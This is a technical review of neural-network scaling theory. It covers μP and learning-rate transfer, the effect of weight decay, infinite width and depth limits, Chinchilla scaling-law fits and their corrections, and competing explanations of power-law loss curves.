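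A model can train lazily without being wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any smooth model whose initial output is zero becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant. The larger the constant, the less the parameters need to move to fit the data, and the less the gradients change during training. For the network above, they found that any factor s that shrinks more slowly than 1/n leads to lazy training as n grows, so 1/n is the borderline case.

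In their best-known experiment, a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons labels two-dimensional inputs, and a larger "student" network learns from the labels. Simon and colleagues reproduced it with a student of width 200 whose output was multiplied by α/n. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew and gathered around the three directions of the teacher's neurons. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. The original experiment instead varied the size of the initial weights, which has the same effect in this kind of network.

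Both students fit the training data in two dimensions, so Chizat and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 input dimensions, 1,000 training examples and 50 student neurons. The test loss rose as larger initial weights made training lazier, even when they stopped each run at its best point. They also trained a widened version of the VGG-11 network to recognize CIFAR-10 images. It got 89.7 per cent of test images right with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent with lazy training. A simpler method that never learns features reached 84.2 per cent. Part of the gap between ordinary and lazy training comes from slow optimization, since the lazy network got only 61 per cent of its training images right. Another group's specially designed linearized network had reached 77.4 per cent on test images, still well below ordinary training.

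### Deriving the maximal update parameterization

The factor 1/n keeps the representations changing in a network with one hidden layer. Deeper networks need a rule for each layer, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu found in 2021 and called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Yang and a larger group extended it from stochastic gradient descent to other optimizers in *Tensor Programs V* (2022).

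μP follows from two demands. Activations must stay at a typical size of about 1 however wide the network is, and training must change the activations in every layer, and the output, by about 1. The derivation uses the same arithmetic as before: n independent random terms of size 1 add up to about √n, and n terms that agree in sign add up to about n.

In a network with d input components, two hidden layers of width n and one output, each neuron in the second hidden layer adds up n activations multiplied by random weights. For the total to be about 1, each weight must be about 1/√n, which means a variance of 1/n. The output weights must be smaller, about 1/n, which means a variance of 1/n². This is because they determine which way training moves each hidden activation to improve the output. Once training starts, the changes in the activations therefore line up with the output weights, and the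 n products add up instead of cancelling.

The learning rates for stochastic gradient descent come from the same reasoning:

- The gradient for an output weight is proportional to its neuron's activation, which is about 1. If all n output weights take a step of size η, the output changes by about nη, so their learning rate must shrink as 1/n.
- The gradient for a weight between hidden layers includes an output weight as a factor and is therefore about 1/n. Each neuron has n such weights whose steps add up, which cancels the 1/n, so the learning rate stays constant.
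- The gradient for an input weight is also about 1/n, but only d of them feed each neuron, and d does not grow. The learning rate must therefore grow in proportion to n.

Adam, the optimizer behind many language models, rescales every gradient so that each weight moves by about η regardless of the gradient's size. Only the number of steps that add up then matters. With η as a common base rate, the full rule is:

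| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate (SGD) | Learning rate (Adam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1/d | ηn | η |
| Between hidden layers | 1/n | η | η/n |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/n² | η/n | η/n |

Common software instead gives the output weights a variance of 1/n and uses one learning rate for all layers. *Tensor Programs V* shows what goes wrong with a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has one input, one output, n hidden neurons and no activation function, so f(x) = (V · U)x, where U lists the input weights, with variance 1, and V the output weights, with variance 1/n. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the weights are U + θV and V + θU, where θ depends on the error. The output is then

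f(x) = (V · U + θ U · U + θ V · V + θ² U · V)x.

The term U · U is a sum of n squares, so it is about n. At width 1,000, a single step changes the output by about a thousand times θ. Under μP the same term is multiplied by 1/n, and all the other terms also stay at 1 or below.

Dividing the single learning rate by n would prevent the explosion, but the input weights would then barely move. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) would likewise stop learning as the model widens. No single learning rate suits every layer in standard parameterization, because some layers learn too fast and others too slowly.

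μP also explains why the best learning rate can stay the same. As n grows, training at a given base rate η approaches the training of one infinite network. The curve of final loss against η therefore approaches a fixed curve, and its lowest point approaches a fixed value. *Tensor Programs V* compares this to choosing a constant c to multiply a sum of n random numbers. The best c keeps shrinking as n grows, but if c is written as α/√n, the best α settles down. Someone who finds that α = 1 is best for 100 numbers can use it for a million.

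### Tuning small models for large ones

Yang and colleagues tested this on language models in 2022. They tuned a small model by trying many random combinations of settings, then copied the best combination to a large model without tuning the large one.

In a translation task, the large model had 40 million parameters and the small one, a quarter as wide, had 4 million. The compute needed for 5 trials on the large model was enough for 64 on the small one. Over 25 repetitions of the whole search, the median translation score was 35.33 with settings copied from the small model and 35.00 with direct tuning of the large one. Copying settings in the standard parameterization made training diverge.

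They then tuned a 13-million-parameter version of BERT, an early language model, and copied the settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters. All the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 with the published settings.

The paper's largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Its settings came from tuning a 40-million-parameter model, which took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large one. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with the original settings, and did about as well across a set of benchmarks as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. But the two runs differed in more than their settings. The new baseline run represented word positions differently by mistake, and the μP model used higher numerical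 precision because it kept diverging without it. The smaller experiments are therefore better evidence that transfer works, and the GPT-3 run mainly shows that it takes relatively little compute at that scale.

Yang and colleagues also reported that settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not transfer, because the right amount depends on how much data there is as well as on the size of the model. Transfer also required a minimum size, such as a width of about 256.

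Developers have since widely adopted the method. Several language models with published recipes used variants of μP, and the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it did too. Researchers have also extended the rule well beyond the networks for which Yang and Hu derived it. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) lists versions for other optimizers and architectures. Language models now often use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), researchers have also tried μP on these. Besides making such a layer wider, developers can change the number of experts, their size and the share of them that each input uses. Simon and colleagues think theorists still have to clarify how the limits of these dimensions interact.

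### Why a small network is a good enough guide

Transferring settings from a small network to a large one is useful only because the best settings converge with width much sooner than the loss does. If the small network's loss were also close to its infinite-width limit, nobody would need the large network. The argument from a common limit does not explain why the settings converge sooner, which *Tensor Programs V* pointed out and left unexplained.

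Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, treat the puzzle as a comparison of rates. Let aₙ be the difference between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width. Let bₙ be the distance between the best hyperparameters at the two widths, and cₙ the extra loss at infinite width from using the hyperparameters that are best at width n. The loss curve is shaped like a parabola near its minimum, so cₙ is proportional to bₙ². They call transfer fast if cₙ shrinks faster than aₙ. If aₙ falls as n^(−α) and bₙ as n^(−β), transfer is fast when β > α/2.

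They also proved that tuning a small model saves computation exactly when transfer is fast. Suppose there is one hyperparameter to tune, the computation for a run grows as n², and both aₙ and bₙ fall as 1/n. A hundredfold increase in computation then reduces the excess loss by a factor of about 6 with direct tuning and 10 with transfer.

μP does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues proved that it occurs for the ridge penalty in a model with fixed random features, where aₙ and bₙ both fall as 1/n. They then trained a network with one hidden layer under μP to decide whether points in 64 dimensions lay inside or outside a ball. The best learning rate kept drifting as they widened the network, and it converged too slowly for transfer to save anything. Such networks need an enormous number of neurons to represent a ball well, so the researchers suspect that networks of feasible width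 do not follow the infinite limit on this task. In another artificial task, the best learning rate was stable up to a width of 8,192 and then suddenly shifted.

Transfer worked much better on text. With small transformers trained by Adam, the best learning rate at width 128 was still essentially the best at width 2,048, even though the loss kept improving with width n, at a rate of only about n^(−0.5). To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues split the change in loss at each step into contributions from different directions in each weight matrix. The 60 most important directions produced most of the improvement, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The many remaining directions accounted for most of the benefit of extra width, but their contribution depended only weakly on the learning rate. The top 60 directions therefore determine the best learning rate, which is why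 it changes so little with width.

This explanation also fits a case in which transfer was worse. Muon, a newer optimizer, spreads its updates more evenly over directions. When Muon replaced Adam, the improvement was less concentrated in a few directions, and the learning rate tuned at width 128 was noticeably far from the best one at large widths. The evidence is still qualitative, because measuring the rates properly would take a fine search over learning rates at each of many widths.

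Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, approached the problem from the mathematical side and gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges in a deep linear network. After one step of gradient descent, the network's output is a polynomial in η. Under μP, all the coefficients beyond the linear one vanish as the width grows, so the loss becomes a parabola in η with a lowest point that can be calculated. For a single training example x with d components, and L trainable layers, the best learning rate is

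η = d/(L‖x‖²).

At width n, the best learning rate differs from this value by at most about 1/√n. In the standard parameterization, the best learning rate goes to zero as width grows. Hayou also proved convergence after any fixed number of steps if the limiting loss has a single lowest point, but gave no rate of convergence for later steps. The proof therefore does not show that transfer is fast in the sense of Ghosh and colleagues. It also covers only linear networks trained by gradient descent with the first and last layers fixed. In Hayou's experiments, the learning rate also transferred in ReLU networks trained with Adam.

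There is still no proof that the best settings are independent of width in general networks. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that keeping activations and their first updates stable does not by itself ensure this, particularly when training takes many more steps than a layer has neurons, as most real training runs do.

### How much of the transfer comes from weight decay

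A more serious challenge came from measurements during long runs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested the assumption that μP makes about alignment. They describe a layer by Y = WX, where X holds its inputs and Y its outputs. The relative change in the outputs after an update ΔW is

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = r · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

The alignment ratio r measures how much better the inputs line up with the update than with the existing weights. μP assumes that r grows as √n. It therefore scales the relative change in the weights as 1/√n to keep the relative change in the outputs constant.

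When Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models, r depended on width only at the very start of training and soon fell to about 1 at every width. They trace this to batches that are large compared with the width. The update from a single example points exactly along that example's input, but the update from a batch mixes many inputs and lines up only weakly with each. If the inputs and their error signals were random and unrelated, r would be about √(1 + n/B) for width n and a batch of B inputs. At width 2,048, that is about 45 for a single input and 1.001 for a million.

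Once r is about 1, narrow and wide networks need the same relative change in their weights, and following μP makes the wide network learn too slowly. Weight decay often corrects this. It shrinks the weights slightly at every step, while the updates make them grow, and the two effects eventually balance. At that point, with Adam, the relative change in the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay.

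When a network is made four times as wide, μP divides η by 4. In the usual software, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. If λ stays the same, the relative change in the weights is halved, as μP is designed to do. In the "independent" version of weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λ, so keeping λ the same is equivalent to multiplying it by 4 in the usual version. This leaves ηλ and the relative change in the weights unchanged, so independent weight decay cancels μP's adjustment after the early part of training.

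Four earlier groups had found that learning rates transfer well only with independent weight decay, and Kosson and colleagues saw the same in models with up to a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens (pieces of text). They conclude that μP mainly acts as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and they could largely replace it with a longer explicit warmup. The need for independent weight decay is well supported. The warmup explanation is newer and rests mostly on one family of models, but it fits the measurements and explains a result that μP alone does not predict.

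The finding undermines μP's formula more than its goal. Learning rates transferred when the relative change in the representations was the same at every width, which is close to what Yang and Hu originally required. But their calculation of how to achieve this assumes a width much larger than the batch size. Tuning rules can therefore work in practice for reasons other than those in their derivation, so successful transfer is weaker evidence for the infinite-width theory than it first seemed.

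### Two limits of infinite depth

Very deep networks usually have residual connections, which means that each block of layers adds something to its input instead of replacing it. With L blocks,

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + s Fₖ(hₖ),

where Fₖ is the function that block k computes. If s stayed at 1, the running total h would grow without limit as L increased. The arithmetic of random and agreeing terms now applies to blocks in place of neurons, and it gives two candidates for s.

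At the start of training, the blocks' contributions are random and add up to about s√L. With s = 1/√L, the total is about 1. As L grows, h moves randomly from block to block, and a stochastic differential equation describes its path. With s = 1/L, the random contributions add up to only about 1/√L and disappear in the limit, but the contributions that training creates can still align and add up to about 1. h then changes smoothly from block to block and follows an ordinary differential equation.

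The choice of s affects how much each block can learn. In a network of 100 blocks with s = 1/√L = 0.1, changes of size 1 in every block would add up to 10 if they all pointed in the same direction. To keep the total near 1, each block can change its own output by only about 0.1, and by less in a deeper network. This resembles the lazy regime in wide networks. With s = 1/L = 0.01, every block can change its output by about 1.

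Dey and colleagues found in 2025 that transformers in these two limits arrive at qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues, who cite this result, think it is still unclear which limit is more important to study.

Evidence on whether hyperparameters transfer across depth is mixed too. In *Tensor Programs V*, hyperparameters transferred only if the transformer normalized its activations before each block rather than after it, and even then the best size for the initial weights changed with depth. In Hayou's formula for a network without residual connections, the best learning rate falls as 1/L. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree. It finds that learning rates do not transfer in the original design of nGPT, a transformer that keeps its vectors at a fixed length, but transfer almost perfectly after a change in how its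 settings scale.

### Limits that depend on the order

The order in which width and depth are taken to infinity matters in plain networks, but not in residual networks with suitable scaling. Suppose a signal passes through L random linear layers of width n, with weights of variance 1/n. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor near 1, and the logarithm of the total factor has a mean of about −L/n and a variance of about 2L/n. If n goes to infinity first, both go to zero at any fixed depth, and the signal keeps its length. If L goes to infinity first, the mean falls faster than the random spread around it grows, and the signal shrinks to zero. Neither limit describes a real network with 100 layers of width 1,000, for which the mean is about −0.1 and the variance about 0.2. To describe such networks, theorists let L and n go to infinity together with their ratio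 fixed.

The same problem arises with data. Suppose a dataset contains N examples, each with P independent components of variance 1. If N goes to infinity while P stays fixed, the variance measured in the data approaches 1 in every direction. But if N is always four times P, the measured variances range from 0.25 to 2.25, even with millions of examples. A network would then be trained on data with strong and weak directions that the underlying distribution doesn't have. A theory that takes N to infinity first leaves out this error.

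If theorists take the model's size to infinity first, the network can fit a fixed training set perfectly, so the theory cannot describe how the loss improves as the model grows. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation increase the parameters and the training data roughly in proportion. Simon and colleagues therefore think theorists will probably have to let the two grow together to explain the scaling laws of such models, and perhaps hyperparameter transfer as well. Kosson and colleagues found that the alignment assumption fails because of the ratio of batch size to width, which also supports this view.

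### Are finite networks approximations of infinite ones?

All of this work rests on the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that finite networks approximate infinite ones. The name comes from how engineers solve equations for heat or airflow on a computer. They divide space and time into a grid, and a finer grid gives a smaller error but takes more computation. On this view, width and depth set the fineness of the grid. A larger network does better because it is closer to the ideal infinite one, and a smaller network's only advantage is that it needs less computation. The same view might apply to the learning rate, batch size and amount of data.

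If so, finite size should usually make performance worse, and a general benefit that only finite size could supply would refute the hypothesis.

The best direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained GPT-3-style transformers of widths from 256 to 32,768 with the same settings under μP. Wider networks did at least as well at every point in training, apart from one brief period that they attribute to noise. In the standard parameterization, wider networks were sometimes worse, so the pattern appears only when the networks approach a sensible limit. The test used only one random seed per width and four-layer networks. The experiments of Ghosh and colleagues also support the hypothesis. The strongest directions made almost identical contributions in networks of different widths, as they would if all the networks were approximating the same infinite network.

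Finite size can help. In the quadratic networks of Girardin and colleagues, limiting the width reduced overfitting, but well-chosen weight decay did the same, so this case does not refute the hypothesis.

Learning rates are a harder case. Large steps steer training towards regions where the loss surface is less curved, which sometimes improves performance on new data. Smaller steps can therefore do worse even when compute is not a constraint, which should not happen if a finite learning rate is only a coarse approximation to infinitely small steps. Researchers have reproduced the effect of step size in full-batch training by adding a penalty on curvature to a model with infinitely small steps. The benefit therefore doesn't require large steps, and the hypothesis survives, but only because theorists changed the infinite model after seeing what the finite one did.

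That flexibility makes the hypothesis difficult to test, because a defender can respond to any apparent benefit of finite size by proposing a different limit or an extra penalty, and depth already offers two limits. Even if the hypothesis is true, it could be of little use for some tasks. In the experiment with the ball, the best learning rate was still changing at widths of many thousands, so the infinite network was a poor guide to any network the researchers could feasibly train. A more precise version would have to specify the limit in advance and predict how quickly the error shrinks as a network grows.

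## Scaling laws for loss

Engineers already predict how quickly the loss falls as a language model grows, though they do it by fitting a curve to smaller runs rather than by solving for a limit. The usual curve is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers come from the fit. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.

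E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents set how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters reduces A/N^α by about a fifth and doesn't change the other terms.

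In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

### The best split of a compute budget

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the network computes its output, and in four more when the training code computes the gradient. With C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

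αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best split, then, adding 1 per cent to the parameters helps exactly as much as adding 1 per cent to the data. Solving for the two quantities gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the best split of compute C between parameters and tokens, the loss above E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so their ratio stays constant.

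Chinchilla's training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. For that budget, the formula with the 2022 constants gives an optimum of about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in two other ways, and both gave a ratio near 20. The formula predicts a loss of 1.930 at its optimum, only 0.007 lower than for Chinchilla. Predicted loss changes so little near the optimum that a small error in the constants can more than halve the estimated optimal model size.

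### How the constants changed

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the disagreement to errors in the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. The printed value of β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The original team later confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The early stop also explains their reported error bars, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

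| | Hoffmann and colleagues (rounded) | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute | 93 | 18 |

The predicted loss barely changed, but the recommended ratio fell to a fifth of its previous value and is now consistent with the other two methods. B is still very uncertain, with a standard error of about 1,300. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which the formula fits badly.

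Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15.2 per cent from those implied by the listed widths and depths. They refitted the law with three versions of the parameter counts, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time.

Twenty tokens per parameter remains the usual rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute. Developers often train a smaller model on more tokens per parameter, because it needs less compute to run afterwards. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model trained on 234 tokens per parameter can match the loss of one trained on 20 with 62 per cent fewer parameters, but needs 67 per cent more training compute.

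No single set of constants has replaced the 2022 ones. Developers train a series of small models of increasing size with their own data and architecture, then fit a new curve to the results. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports Microsoft's fit for the mixture-of-experts family that includes the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 as L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428(C/10²²)^(−0.177). The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply a compute exponent of 0.178 for a different architecture and different data. The match is encouraging but may be partly luck, because a different estimate of E would have changed either exponent.

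### Rival explanations of the power law

One family of explanations derives the scaling exponent from the dimension of the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface, and a network with N parameters divides it into about N cells and fits a linear function in each. Each cell is then about N^(−1/d) wide. The error of a linear fit to a smooth function grows as the square of the cell's width, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.35 would require about 11 dimensions. Testing this explanation requires measuring d separately, because otherwise d could be chosen to match the observed exponent.

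Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn many discrete skills, starting with those needed most often. Suppose the i-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to i^(−ρ), with ρ above 1. A network that has learned the m most common skills still incurs loss on the rarer ones, whose total frequency is proportional to m^(−(ρ−1)). If the number of skills a network can hold grows in proportion to N, then α = ρ − 1. The loss curve is smooth because it combines many sudden gains, as in the quadratic networks described earlier.

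This theory also links the two exponents. If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, D tokens are enough to learn skills with a frequency above roughly 1/D, so m grows as D^(1/ρ). The data exponent is then β = α/(1 + α), or about 0.26 when α is 0.35. This is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues published, but about five standard errors below the corrected value of 0.366. Fixing the error in the curve fit therefore removed much of the support for this simple version of the theory.

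Kernel regression leads to a power law in a similar way. It learns a mode of the kernel once the mode's eigenvalue exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/P, where P is the number of examples. If the eigenvalue of mode k falls as k^(−1−a) and the squared strength of that mode in the target falls as k^(−1−b), then P examples are enough to learn modes up to about k = P^(1/(1+a)). The remaining modes contribute an error proportional to P^(−b/(1+a)). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, sixteen times as much data halves the error.

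Real networks are not exactly kernel methods, so this exponent would be of little use if small departures changed it. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, studied these departures with a method physicists use for systems that look alike at different scales. They remove the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, which the data cannot yet determine, and rescale the remaining modes to cover the original range. If the equations keep their form after this step, the system is self-similar and its learning curve follows a power law. They then add a small term proportional to the fourth power of the error and track how this term changes as they repeat the procedure. The term can represent the effects of finite width or a change to the loss function.

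For the networks they study, the extra term matters less as the dataset grows, and the learning curve approaches that of an infinitely wide network. They also calculate the leading correction at finite P. This convergence would explain why networks that differ in detail can share an exponent, but it fails when b is negative, because the extra term then grows. The calculation also starts from lazy training and adds only weak non-linearity, so it does not yet describe a language model whose representations change substantially.

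The calculation assumes that the kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law but doesn't explain why they would. Power-law scaling may not require power laws in the data. In 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues found such scaling on artificial data without an explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs.

### Superposition

A language model has to represent more things than its hidden vectors have dimensions. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens may have only a few thousand numbers in each hidden vector. To study this, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a small network to compress inputs into m numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. The inputs had up to 10,240 possible features, each appearing with its own frequency.

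The network can give each of the m most common features its own perpendicular direction and ignore the rest. The loss then comes from the ignored features and has exponent ρ − 1, as in the theory of skills. The network can also store all the features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and then the loss comes from interference between them. When many vectors share m dimensions and are as nearly perpendicular as possible, their squared overlaps are about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. If the frequencies are very uneven, the rare features dominate the loss and the exponent rises to 2(ρ − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this rule but can only partly explain it.

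They checked the idea on four families of openly released language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between token vectors in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depended on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). In the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, N grew as m^2.52, so a loss proportional to 1/m would give α = 0.40, compared with the measured value of about 0.35.

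That is fairly close for a prediction with no adjustable exponent, but the number 2.52 reflects how designers chose to combine width and depth. If depth grew in proportion to width, N would grow as m³ and α would be 1/3. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents for parameters and data are both 1/3. The loss above E would then fall as C^(−1/6), and the best ratio of tokens to parameters would be (B/A)³ for every compute budget. Theorists would need to explain A and B, which most of them now estimate by fitting to data.

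Liu and colleagues did not study the data term, and they could only guess at the loss that comes from limited depth. They note that designers of models above 70 billion parameters have mostly added layers rather than width, so the exponent may change above that size.

### Predicting an exponent from the statistics of text

These theories mostly express the exponent in terms of quantities that are hard to measure. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) instead uses two quantities that can be measured. It predicts only how the loss falls with the amount of data when neither model size nor training time limits the loss.

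The first quantity is the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart, which falls as n^(−c). A training set of P tokens has sampling noise of about 1/√P, and a correlation weaker than the noise is undetectable. The model can therefore use earlier tokens only up to a distance n* at which the two are equal:

(n*)^(−c) ≈ P^(−1/2), so n* grows as P^(1/(2c)).

The other quantity is the uncertainty that remains about the next token when the previous n tokens are known. It approaches its final value as n^(−γ). Substituting n* for n gives a loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2c)). More data helps because it lets the model use more distant tokens. The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within distance n* well, so that its loss is limited by n* itself.

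Cagnetta and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They found c by counting pairs of tokens at different distances and fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. They couldn't find γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so they used a trained network's average loss at each context length to estimate the remaining uncertainty.

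| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Uncertainty exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 dataset sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 dataset sizes | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The measured exponents, given as 95 per cent intervals, come from networks trained from scratch on datasets of increasing size. The researchers did not adjust the prediction to fit these exponents, and it agrees with them very well. For TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as larger datasets are added to the fit, to between 0.149 and 0.175 with twelve dataset sizes. Some decline is expected, because n* eventually approaches the longest context the model can read.

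A more detailed test also supported the theory. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted a learning curve for each context length n, then divided the amount of data by n^(2c) and multiplied the loss by n^γ. The rescaled curves nearly coincided. At distances of up to twelve tokens, the loss also approached its final value faster than the predicted overall rate, as the derivation requires.

Some of the inputs are less independent than the phrase "from first principles" suggests. The value of γ comes from a trained network, although models with different designs gave consistent values. For WikiText, the central value of γ is based on three points, and c is estimated only from distances up to 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations follow a different slope. With LLaMA-style networks on TinyStories, the curves lined up best when c was about 0.65. That value would predict an exponent of 0.25, but the measured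 loss still fell with an exponent of 0.185.

The fits also used the loss without subtracting the irreducible part, so the exponents are not comparable with the β of 0.366 in the law for L(N, D), which describes the loss above E. In these experiments, n* reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models have contexts of more than 100,000. Even so, this is the first prediction of a language model's scaling exponent from measured properties of the text, and the strongest evidence so far that such exponents can be derived.

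### Whether the fits deserve the name of laws

The values of A, B and E change with the data and the architecture, but this is no objection to the law, since resistance in Ohm's law also differs from wire to wire. A more serious problem is that the measurements are often not enough to determine the law's form or its exponents.

Over a limited range, a curve with a lower E and a smaller exponent can look almost the same as one with a higher E and a larger exponent. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this affects predictions on four published ladders. They ran the standard fitting procedure, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest measured compute. The compute predicted for a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 on one ladder and 146 on another. Part of the difference came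 from poor fitting, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 per cent. But on artificial data, the predictions of two curves that were both within 1 per cent of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

The design of the ladder can make this worse. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, and the fit can hardly separate their two terms when α and β are similar. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) applied a test for this problem to 24 published designs, and 13 failed.

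Small errors in loss also correspond to large errors in compute. Under the refitted law, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.01 takes about 45 per cent more compute. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 small runs from an open project called Delphi to forecast the loss of seven larger ones, the biggest of which used 333 times the compute of any run in the fit. The standard formula missed by 0.149 on average, which makes it too inaccurate for planning that far beyond the fitted runs. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018. A machine-learning model that used each run's settings to correct the formula's errors reduced the average error to 0.009.

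Researchers also disagree about whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. *Neural Scaling Universality* finds that it is, both in the Chinchilla runs and in another collection, Farseer. *Skaling* (2026) also analyses the Farseer runs but finds that the ratio falls as compute grows. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times beyond the range of the data, the standard formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the alternative formula and direct estimates from the runs give 20 to 40.

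Even the choice of which parameters to count affects the exponent α. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that adding the same number of parameters to every model's count changes α, because that number is a larger fraction of a small model's count than of a large one's. In earlier work that they cite, including the word embeddings raised the exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. This is one reason Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law differs from Hoffmann's. A theorist deriving α must therefore specify which parameters to count.

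It is unclear how much architecture and optimizer change the exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep architectures to share the same data exponent and differ only in the constant in front. They expect kernel methods and shallow networks to do much worse, since these cannot learn even simple artificial grammars. Convolutional networks (which apply the same weights at every position) improve faster than transformers on some artificial hierarchical data, so a better exponent for language may also be possible. The evidence on optimizers is poor. One of the designs that failed the coverage test compared optimizers by their fitted exponents, and the paper that made this comparison had already reported that it was not robust.

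Within one carefully built family of models, loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, and this finding can fairly be called a law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The exponents are not yet universal constants, and a fit to one family should be checked before it is trusted far beyond its range.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, and it is a poor guide to performance on any particular task. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, each with the same independent chance of success. If that chance rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 35 per cent, while the success rate on a one-token task rises only from 80 to 90 per cent. Two models with the same loss can also differ in which tokens they predict well. According to the safety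 report, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were consistent with scaling laws.

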